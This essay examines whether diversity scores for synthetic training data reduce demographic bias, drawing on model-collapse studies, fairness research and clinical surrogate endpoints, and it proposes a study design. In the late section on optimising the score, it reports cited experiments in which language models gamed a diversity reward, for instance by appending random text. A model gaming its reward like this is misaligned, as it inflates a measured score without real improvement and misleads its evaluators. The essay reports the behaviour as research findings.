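He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained image generators on chest X-rays and then on earlier generators' output. Women made up 47% of the patients in the real images but 31% by the fourth generation, and patients' ages narrowed towards middle age. A group this large rarely shrinks so much by chance in four rounds, so the generators were probably biased towards men. Generating more images didn't prevent the shift, but mixing in real ones reduced it.

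In an earlier study, *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) found that it is hard to predict which groups will disappear. They trained chains of image generators, and chains of classifiers that each learned from the previous one's labels. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the smaller gender group eventually fell to 0% of the generated pictures. On FairFace, the generated pictures deteriorated badly but the groups' shares stayed stable. On a set of coloured digits, the pictures came to resemble an 8, but the balance between colours changed little.

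When Wyllie and colleagues tested each classifier against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and error rates barely differed between groups. But tests against the original data showed that accuracy had fallen and, on several datasets, that the differences between groups had grown.

They present their proposed repair, STAR, as a simulation of "algorithmic reparation", the idea of using models to redress past discrimination. For each training batch, STAR takes a pool somewhat larger than the batch, labels every record and fills equal quotas for every combination of group and label as far as the pool allows. It then fills any empty places at random.

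Suppose a batch needs 100 records, the pool has 125 and there are four combinations, so each quota is 25.

| Combination | In the pool | Taken by quota | Final batch, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 25 | 52 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The largest combination falls from 60% of the pool to 52% of the batch, but the smallest rises only from 4% to 5%. A combination missing from the pool is also missing from the batch.

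Using STAR to train the generators preserved the balance of groups and labels better than using it only for the classifiers, but it still couldn't keep the groups equal on CelebA. On FairFace, the generators produced too few faces from the smallest combinations of race, age and gender to fill the quotas. Wyllie and colleagues point out that extra copies of small groups can also expose those groups to more mislabelling and faster collapse. STAR uses group labels throughout and doesn't need a diversity score.

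### The fairness-collapse experiment

A model can also become less fair even when every group stays in the data. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by gender and occupation. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 27,752 of the biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. They then compared three ways of continuing.

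- In human-only training, the model trained on the same real biographies again.
- In iterative training, each round's model generated new biographies, but the next round went back to the same starting model and trained that on them.
- In recursive training, one model kept training on its own latest output.

The model generated biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so about half of the average text was human-written. In few-shot generation, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real ones. The number of biographies per profession stayed fixed, so no profession could disappear.

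They measured fairness by giving the model real biographies it had not trained on and asking it to choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the share of women it classified correctly from the share of men. They then squared the 28 differences, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large differences more weight. For example, differences of 30 and 0 points would give about 21, while a simple average would give 15.

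After the first training on human text, this gap was 13.18 points, and the model chose the right profession 80.05% of the time. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 16.07. The table shows the results after four more rounds on human text or five on generated text.

| Training | Final perplexity | Final accuracy | Highest gap | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 12.01 | 74.28% | 12.57 | 12.57 |
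| Iterative, seeded | 15.64 | 77.96% | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Iterative, few-shot | 14.32 | 81.76% | 19.66 | 18.90 |
| Recursive, seeded | 10.55 | 77.38% | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Recursive, few-shot | 11.30 | 71.66% | 18.82 | 13.45 |

The gap grew under all four kinds of training on generated text but not under training on human text alone, which is good evidence that the generated text caused the increase. Some individual differences were very large. In recursive seeded training, the model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses at the start and 43 points less often at the end.

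In the last row, the gap shrank again as accuracy fell, which is not an improvement in any useful sense.

Proskurina and colleagues stress that the disparities grew while perplexity improved, but this contrast is weaker than it sounds because they measured perplexity on the text each model had just trained on. Generated text tends to be predictable, and models get better at predicting text they have seen repeatedly. Perplexity also improved in the human-only training. When He and colleagues tested their models on real clinical notes, perplexity rose from 17 to 787 over four rounds of training on generated text.

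They also conclude that fairness declined before general ability did, but the order is less clear than they suggest. In recursive seeded training, the gap rose from 13.18 to 15.84 in the first round, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely moved. But the gap grew most in the fourth round, by which time the MMLU score had dropped from 42.1 to 33.8.

The results are also noisy. For the profession of model, the gender gap went from 7 points in men's favour to 21 in women's favour, then to 24 in men's favour. The score on SOFA, a separate bias test, worsened from 0.509 to 1.020 in recursive seeded training. The score on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a similar one, ended slightly lower than it began. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of text.

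Proskurina and colleagues tracked only one diversity score from round to round, MTLD, which measures variety of vocabulary. It changed little in most professions while the fairness gaps changed a lot, so it would have given little warning. They didn't compute the Vendi Score, DCScore or any other score based on meaning, so their experiment can't show whether such a score would have changed before the disparities, after them or not at all.

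### A falling score as a warning sign

A diversity score can detect lost variety after a single round of generation. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) took short openings from the training text of three families of open language models and compared the models' continuations with the real ones.

Their main measure is a conditional version of the Vendi Score. It divides the effective number of opening-and-continuation pairs by the effective number of openings, so varied openings alone don't raise it. If there are effectively 40 different pairs and 10 different openings, the score is 4.

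| Source of continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Model, sampling from its full probabilities | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Model, always choosing the likeliest token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

The models' text was 8% to 12% less diverse than the training data even with unrestricted sampling. Always choosing the most likely token, the extreme case of low temperature, increased the reduction to between 31% and 35%. The gap persisted with longer texts and larger models.

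Wu and Farnia recovered part of the loss by generating ten continuations per opening and giving more weight to the less common ones. In a separate test on OLMo, this raised the score from 366 to 377. But reweighting can't restore anything the model never generated. The study also covers only one round and doesn't break down its main results by demographic group, so it doesn't show whether the losses compound or which groups disappear from the data.

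Together, these results justify a limited use of diversity scores. If the score falls over several rounds measured under the same conditions, the generator is probably losing variety. The developer should then check which records are disappearing. A falling score alone doesn't show that any group has suffered, because the generator may have lost only unusual topics or phrasings.

The developer should compare each round's data with the original real data rather than with the previous round's. A 5% fall in the diversity score from one round to the next may look like noise, but ten such falls in a row reduce the score by about 40%.

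A stable or rising diversity score would not show that demographic groups are unharmed, partly because errors can add variety. When He and colleagues repeatedly trained a larger language model on notes about glaucoma patients, the number of different words rose from 11,195 to 37,456, and two other measures of variety in wording also rose. Much of the new vocabulary was irrelevant, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less common.

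Another reason is that losing the smallest group can raise the effective number of groups if the rest become more balanced, as with the city's three groups.

Even a stable count of each group can be misleading. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image generator on pictures of clothes and bags. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

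Zhang and colleagues explain this by separating the records that enter a category from those that leave it. Suppose a dataset has 100 bags and 900 other items. If 45 of the other items become so distorted that they are counted as bags, and 20 bags stop looking like bags, the count rises from 100 to 125 although only 80 of the original bags remain. The same could happen to a demographic group if a classifier assigns the labels. To detect this, a developer has to check whether the records typical of the group's real members remain.

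## What evidence would show that a diversity score reduces harm

Even if more diverse training data made a model's errors more equal, it might not reduce the number of people harmed. The bias claim also depends on more equal errors leading to less harm, which neither the DCScore paper nor the benchmark paper on 21 measures tested.

### Three kinds of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) sorts these harms into five types, three of which relate directly to demographic bias.

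- Allocation harm occurs when a system's decisions withhold money, opportunities or information from a group. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides it into lost opportunities and economic losses.
- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for people because of who they are. The playbook lists alienation, extra work and loss of the system's benefits.
- Representational harm, or harm of depiction, occurs when a system's inputs or outputs repeat unjust beliefs about a group.

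An error gap comes closest to measuring the second kind of harm. If a dictation program gets 5% of words wrong for one group and 15% for another, someone who dictates 1,000 words a day has to correct 50 words if they are in the first group and 150 if they are in the second. But usage records leave out anyone who stopped using the program because of its errors.

Allocation harm can be large even when the error gap is zero. Suppose a program screens 200 men and 200 women for a job. Half of each group is qualified, and the program makes 20 mistakes in each group. Among the men, it rejects 5 who are qualified and passes 15 who are not. Among the women, it rejects 15 who are qualified and passes 5 who are not. Three times as many qualified women as qualified men lose the chance of an interview.

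Harms of depiction often can't be measured by an error rate, because a request for a picture of a nurse has no single right answer. A developer can also cause them without training a model, just by publishing a synthetic dataset full of stereotypes.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) separates a system's behaviour from its effects in the world and places the harm in the effects. Researchers can measure behaviour in a laboratory, but the effects depend on what people do next. For example, a recruiter may prevent an allocation harm by reading the applications a system rejected. Other harms are immediate, such as the time a person loses correcting a dictation program's mistakes.

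The effects also depend on how often people use the system. Suppose better data cuts the rate of false matches in face recognition from 0.5% to 0.2% for one group. If this improvement leads police to run 50,000 searches on that group instead of 10,000, false matches rise from 50 to 100. Twice as many people then face a wrongful accusation, even though the model has improved on every test-set measure.

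### Levelling down

A gap between groups can close because results get worse for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They illustrate it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The table gives invented numbers for their example. Each group includes 100 people who will develop cancer.

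| Version of the system | Black patients caught | White patients caught | Gap | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 20 points | 60 |
| Flags more Black patients | 70 | 80 | 10 points | 50 |
| Levelled down | 70 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| Levelled up | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

The levelled-down version has no gap, but it misses ten more cancers than the version above it and helps no additional Black patients. Worst-group error doesn't reveal the loss either, because the worst-served group's miss rate is 30% in both versions, so the loss shows only in the separate figures for each group.

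Levelling down often satisfies a fairness rule with the least loss of accuracy. A developer who wants to meet the rule and keep accuracy as high as possible will change the decisions the model made with the least confidence, since changing those lowers accuracy least. Some of these decisions affect the better-served group, and changing them makes that group's results worse. Raising the other group to the original level of the better-served group would mean overriding decisions made with more confidence.

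To check how common this is, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets. In the examples they present, performance rose for the worse-off group and fell for the better-off one. The usual reports give only the difference between groups, so they would not have shown the fall. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods made the system miss more positive cases, on average, in every group.

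They still consider gaps useful as warnings, but as a goal they prefer minimum rates, such as catching at least 80% of cancers in every group. Meeting these minimums usually causes more false alarms, which are easy to accept for a scan and much harder to accept for an arrest.

Synthetic data can also level down. In a dataset of fixed size, each extra record for one group replaces a record for another, and bad synthetic records can make a model worse for everyone. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), however, training first on synthetic X-rays improved results for every demographic subgroup on every dataset tested. The gap in AUC between the best- and worst-served subgroups fell from 0.051 to 0.038 on one dataset and from 0.110 to 0.104 on another. The 95% confidence intervals for the first pair (0.027 to 0.075 and 0.021 to 0.055) overlap heavily,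 so the narrower gap is less certain than the general improvement. The comparison also varied the use of synthetic data, so it can't isolate the effect of diversity.

### Diversity-washing

A dataset can look diverse enough to quiet its critics when it isn't. Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, call this diversity-washing. Their main example comes from a test of face-recognition systems that one of them had worked on.

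Companies often quote accuracy rates above 97% for face recognition, but they tend to measure them on good pictures. The evaluation was meant to measure accuracy on poor ones, such as stills from security cameras. For part of the test data, the evaluators degraded real photographs of celebrities step by step. To get kinds of faces that those photographs lacked, they also used commercial software that generates faces with adjustable age, race, hair, pose and lighting.

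In an early trial with race set to vary at random, most of the faces the software produced were white, although the set looked diverse at first glance and had equal numbers of men and women. The software had no variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women.

Whitney and Norman noticed the problem, so their account describes a risk of false confidence, not a documented harm. They give no counts and didn't compute a diversity score. A hypothetical test set might contain 500 white women, 400 white men and 100 Black men, but no Black women. If a system wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs in the three included groups and 1% of pairs of Black women, an evaluator who didn't notice the omission would accurately report a 0.1% false match rate and equal numbers of men and women. Adding more hairstyles and lighting conditions could raise the diversity score, but the test still wouldn't measure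 the false match rate for Black women.

Whitney and Norman's second example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a set of 100,000 synthetic people built from 511 scans of real heads. Only 30 of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had fewer. If the developers used every scan equally often, about 5,900 of the faces would be variations on those 30 men, with different hair, expressions and clothes. They warn of "statistical diversity without representational diversity". They don't test whether such faces make a model worse, but their example is a good reason to report the number of real people each group is based on as well as the number of generated ones.

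Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024) argue more broadly, in *Generating reality and silencing debate*, that companies reduce a social problem to a statistical one when they present synthetic data as a guarantee of diversity. They say this moves decisions about whom to include from data collection, where the people concerned may object, to a company's data-science department, and weakens pressure for other safeguards.

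This commentary gives reasons to expect that a high diversity score would make buyers less likely to ask for error rates by group, but it doesn't measure that effect. To test it, researchers could give hospital buyers the same description of a diagnostic system, add a high diversity score to half of the copies, and count how many buyers ask for those error rates. If the score made them less likely to ask, publishing it could do harm even when the number was correct.

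### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have tools for judging whether a number measures what its users think it measures. *Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applies these tools to 135 image and text datasets whose creators presented them as more diverse. The datasets date from 2022 or earlier, and most are not synthetic.

Only 52.9% of the dataset creators explained why their purpose needed diverse data, and 56.3% gave details of quality control. They used "diverse" to describe variation in weather, verbs, clothing and ethnicity, among other things. Zhao and colleagues also found that creators confused diversity with size and with freedom from bias. Zhao and colleagues warn that apparent links between diversity and bias are not causal, but the claim that diversity reduces bias assumes they are.

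They recommend checking reliability (whether a measurement gives consistent results) and two kinds of validity. The bias claim also requires predictive validity, which is also standard in the social sciences. The table applies all four checks to a diversity score.

| Property | Meaning | A test for a diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Repeating the measurement gives a similar result | Generate the dataset again with new random seeds |
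| Convergent validity | The score agrees with other measures of the same thing | Compare it with people's judgements of variety |
| Discriminant validity | The score ignores unrelated things | Change text length or image brightness |
| Predictive validity | The score forecasts the outcome of interest | Compare it with later errors or harms among real people |

A reliability test can show that a diversity score varies too much between runs to compare two prompts from a single run of each. Suppose one prompt produces datasets that score 38, 41 and 44 in three runs, and another produces datasets that score 40, 43 and 46. The second prompt scores 2 points higher on average, but each prompt's scores span 6 points, so a developer who ran each prompt once could easily have picked the wrong one. Scores also depend on the embedding and the sample size, so *Training with synthetic data for drone detection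 in thermal imagery* (2026) used the same embedding for all its Vendi Scores and repeated the calculation on samples of equal size.

Zhu and colleagues validated DCScore by comparing it with the generator's temperature and with human judgements of diversity. These tests of convergent validity make it more likely that the score measures diversity, but they don't show whether diversity reduces harm.

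Discriminant validity gets less attention. A simple test would be to add spelling mistakes to 5% of the records in one copy of a dataset, and to change 5% of the records in another copy to represent a group missing from the original. If the score rises as much for the mistakes as for the group, it can't serve as evidence about groups.

Of the 135 datasets, 48.5% came with an evaluation of how well models perform after training on them. Zhao and colleagues consider this a poor test of diversity, because a model can do well by learning a shortcut, as the X-ray models did when they used the scanner as a clue. That criticism is fair when the question is whether a dataset is diverse, but it doesn't apply to the claim about bias, which concerns how models behave after training.

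The longest example in Zhao and colleagues' paper is Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs. Its creators wanted more geographical variety to produce fairer models. They clearly defined their measures, including the country of each photograph and the size and shape of objects, but a program inferred the country from the caption and could confuse the country of Georgia with the American state. Zhao and colleagues recommend checking whether the objects themselves differ by region. That would make the measure of geography more believable, but the models' fairness would still need to be tested.

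### What medicine learned about proxies

Medical researchers face a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take many years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, which is something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the strict condition that a surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once you know a patient's surrogate results, knowing which treatment they received should not help you predict their true outcome any better.

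A study of multiple sclerosis, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, breaks the criterion into four testable conditions. For a diversity score, where the "treatment" is a new way of generating data, these conditions would be as follows.

1. The new method reduces harm.
2. The new method raises the score.
3. Higher scores go with less harm.
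4. Among datasets with the same score, the choice of method makes no further difference to harm.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose two methods each raise a dataset's score from 30 to 50. The first adds topics, and worst-group error stays at 20%, while the second adds people from a missing group, and worst-group error falls to 12%. The score fails Prentice's test here because anyone who wants to predict the error also has to know which method the developer used.

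#### The heart drugs

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats, which doctors took as a sign of a higher risk of sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats responded to the drugs, then randomly assigned them to receive either the drugs or a placebo.

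After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. The drugs had improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain the extra deaths at the time.

Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe surrogates that fail because they are not on the causal path to the outcome, or because they lie on only one of several paths. A treatment can also have side effects that the surrogate doesn't measure. Each of these problems has a counterpart in synthetic data. More varied wording may have no effect on a model's errors. Extra records for a small group may fix a shortage of examples while biased labels continue to cause harm. A higher sampling temperature can raise the diversity score while adding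 false records to the dataset.

#### Evidence from many trials

Prentice's criterion is hard to use in practice, partly because a small study may have too little data to detect a remaining effect of treatment. Researchers now prefer to compare many trials, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. They check whether patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

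A developer needs to know whether raising a dataset's diversity score reduces harm, and a correlation between high scores and less harm doesn't establish that. Companies with large budgets might produce datasets with high diversity scores and also test their models carefully on every group. Companies with higher scores would then tend to have less harmful models, even if raising the score had no effect on harm at any of them.

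Few surrogates pass the stricter test. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which only 23% of surrogates had a strong correlation (0.85 or more) with the treatment's effect on survival, while 52% had a correlation of 0.7 or less. A surrogate that works for one cancer may fail for another, so evidence that a diversity score predicts harm in face recognition would be only weak evidence that it predicts harm in hiring.

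A warning may also apply only in some contexts. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the heart drug, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions. Similarly, the failure of one diversity score would not discredit every score in every use.

Two practices from medicine would transfer easily to research on diversity scores. Manyara and colleagues advise researchers to record the true outcome even when a trial is too small to support a conclusion about it, because doing so can reveal unexpected deaths. Where there is enough evidence, researchers can also calculate the smallest change in the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Nobody yet knows how much a diversity score would have to rise to predict fewer errors.

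### The missing study

A study of the bias claim has to separate the effect of the diversity score from that of the groups' shares, since the two often change together. It needs training sets with skewed and equal group shares at both low and high scores. Equal shares are included only for comparison, since the right shares depend on the use.

1. Generate far more records than the study needs, specifying group, topic and correct label in each prompt.
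2. Have people check the labels, and keep the proportion of wrong labels the same for every group and every dataset.
3. Draw datasets of 10,000 records, with either a 90/10 or a 50/50 split between two groups. For each split, make some datasets repetitive and others varied.
4. Raise the score in more than one way, for example with new topics in some datasets and with more varied members of each group in others. Without this step, the study can't test Prentice's fourth condition.
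5. Compute at least two diversity scores with fixed settings, and check that the "high" datasets score higher in every run.
6. Train the same model in the same way on each dataset.
7. Repeat everything with several generators and random seeds. Four generators and ten seeds give 160 datasets, before counting the different ways of raising the score.

The generators should differ in quality. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) proves a limit on the error of a model trained on data in which synthetic records balance groups and outcomes together. For example, if a hospital has records of 500 healthy men, 400 ill men, 80 healthy women and 20 ill women, full balancing adds 100 ill men, 420 healthy women and 480 ill women, so that each combination has 500 records. The model's error, averaged over the four combinations, is then at most the lowest possible average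 plus twice the generator's error. A good generator therefore adds little error, but the guarantee is of no use when the generator is bad. If a study used only one generator and harm didn't fall, researchers couldn't tell whether the fault lay with diversity or with that generator.

#### Testing on real people

The models should be tested on cases from real people. Some practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that they use the same or similar models to produce training data and test data. If the generator misrepresents a group, the error would then appear in both datasets, and a model that repeated it would be marked correct.

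A serious argument for synthetic test cases is that small groups have too few real ones. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) proposes generating a large synthetic cohort for each combination of age, sex and ethnicity. The paper compares both the results from such a cohort and those from a small real sample with the results from a large real sample.

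The synthetic cohort can do better in that comparison. If a model's true accuracy for a group is 80%, a test on 30 real patients will typically be off by about 7 points, so a synthetic cohort that is off by 3 points would be more accurate. But only the large real sample can show that the error is 3 points and not 15, and generating more synthetic patients doesn't reduce it. With 100,000 synthetic patients, the usual formula gives a margin of error of a quarter of a point, even though the estimate is still off by 3 points. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports the same fault in research that treats synthetic data as real, where the confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the generator.

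The census experiment by Andrey and colleagues is a good example for this part of the study. They tested their classifiers on real records and reported four performance measures, which guards against selecting only the most favorable one.

The main outcome should be worst-group error, provided that no group's error rises by more than, say, 1 percentage point. This condition is meant to catch levelling down. The measured worst-group error tends to be too high because it is the largest of several uncertain estimates. If a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of five groups, and the test has 100 people from each, the worst observed rate will average about 13.5%. Researchers can avoid this bias by using half of the test data to find the worst-served group and the other half to measure its error.

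#### What the results would mean

The table gives four invented patterns of worst-group error.

| Pattern | Low score, skewed shares | High score, skewed shares | Low score, equal shares | High score, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 23% | 12% | 15% |

In pattern A, a higher score lowers the error whatever the shares are. This would support the claim if it held for most generators and for each way of raising the score. In pattern B, only the shares matter, which would refute the idea that the score has value of its own. In pattern C, variety helps once a group has enough records, which would justify using the score after fixing the shares. Pattern D would mean that raising the score does damage, perhaps by adding inaccurate records.

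Pattern B also shows why the study needs all four combinations. Someone comparing only the first and last columns would see the error fall from 20% to 12% and could credit the diversity score with a gain that came entirely from the shares.

A study refutes the claim that a higher diversity score reduces harm only if its confidence interval excludes any benefit large enough to matter. A result of "no significant difference" is not enough by itself. For example, if a study estimates that a higher score lowers the error by 1 point, with a confidence interval from a 5-point fall to a 3-point rise, the claim could still be true.

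#### How many people to test

Suppose 3 percentage points is the smallest difference worth finding, and one arm of the study, meaning one kind of training set, gives the worst-served group an error rate of 10% and another gives it 13%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of test cases each arm needs is then

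*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

In this formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much individual results vary, and the last term is the squared difference between the two rates. Because the difference is squared, small differences take many cases to detect. Distinguishing 10% from 11% takes about 14,750 cases per arm.

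All 1,770 cases have to come from the group in question. If the group makes up 5% of the population and researchers recruit at random, they need about 35,400 people. A much smaller sample can't settle the question. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) likewise argues that thirty human survey respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction.

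Testing every model on the same people greatly reduces the number of people needed. If two models have error rates of 10% and 13%, and exactly one of them is wrong for only 5% of people, about 430 people are enough to detect the difference. But finding out whether the score's effect depends on group shares, as in pattern C, takes about twice as many cases per arm as comparing two arms.

Adding test cases doesn't remove the variation between training runs. If worst-group error typically varies by 2 points between runs with different seeds, the difference between two single models has an uncertainty of about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the effect the study is designed to detect. With ten runs per arm, the uncertainty falls to 0.9 points.

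### Following a deployment

A good result on real test cases would justify a trial in practice. Hospitals, for example, could switch in random order from a model trained on the usual data to one trained on the more diverse data. Researchers would count late diagnoses, unnecessary scans and hours of extra work for each demographic group. They would need to count these outcomes because a model that correctly flags 80 patients instead of 60 may not get anyone treated sooner if a clinic has only 50 free appointments a week.

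The outcome a study measures has to match the kind of harm. For a hiring system, it could be the share of qualified applicants in each group who get an interview. For a dictation program, it could be the time people spend on corrections and the number who stop using the program. For generated pictures, researchers would have to ask members of the groups depicted how the pictures portray them, and include open-ended questions so that people can raise objections the researchers hadn't listed.

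Such a trial needs more people than the laboratory study, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. With 100 patients per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their results, the required sample rises from 1,770 patients per arm to about 5,270 patients, or 53 hospitals, per arm. All of these patients would have to belong to the group being studied. That may be impossible for rare conditions and small groups, for which a careful record of individual cases may be the best available evidence.

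### When developers optimise the score

The study described so far tests a score that nobody has a reason to inflate. The relation between the score and harm may change once a company rewards its staff for raising the score, or a program searches for data that maximises it. Mittelstadt and colleagues connect levelling down with Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

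In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), researchers rewarded a language model for answering school mathematics problems correctly and for giving answers that differed from one another. The model learned to give the correct answer and then add random text, which raised its diversity score without losing the reward for correctness. When the researchers counted diversity only to the extent that a response resembled the question, the model added random text that sounded related to the question. The problem did not occur when a second model judged the quality of the whole response.

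*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar failure. Rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made the responses extremely long and badly lowered test performance. Penalizing length shortened the responses, but accuracy stayed poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct responses worked. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a system with several safeguards. A response must reach a certain quality before its diversity counts, and it loses points for excessive length, the wrong language or broken formatting.

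These experiments rewarded single responses and did not involve demographic groups. But the lesson probably applies to datasets too, because anyone who maximises a score will tend to find the easiest kind of variety first. Quality checks can rule out nonsense, but they give no reason to add a missing group when a new topic would raise the score more.

The study could test this directly by giving several teams the same generator, budget and number of records.

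- One team raises the diversity score by any means.
- Another raises it subject to checks on quality and a minimum number of records for each group.
- A third ignores the score and tries to lower worst-group error on a small set of real cases.
- A fourth generates data in the usual way, for comparison.

The researchers would then test all the models on people whose data no team had seen. Suppose, before the contest, datasets with a 10% higher score had a worst-group error 1 point lower. If the first team doubles its score and its worst-group error doesn't change, the score has failed as a target, although it may still be a useful warning sign when nobody is trying to raise it. If the third team does best, developers who have some labelled real cases would do better to focus on those.

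The researchers should also keep one diversity score secret, computed with a different embedding. If the first team's official score doubles while the secret one stays flat, the increase probably comes from a weakness in the official embedding rather than from a more varied set of people.
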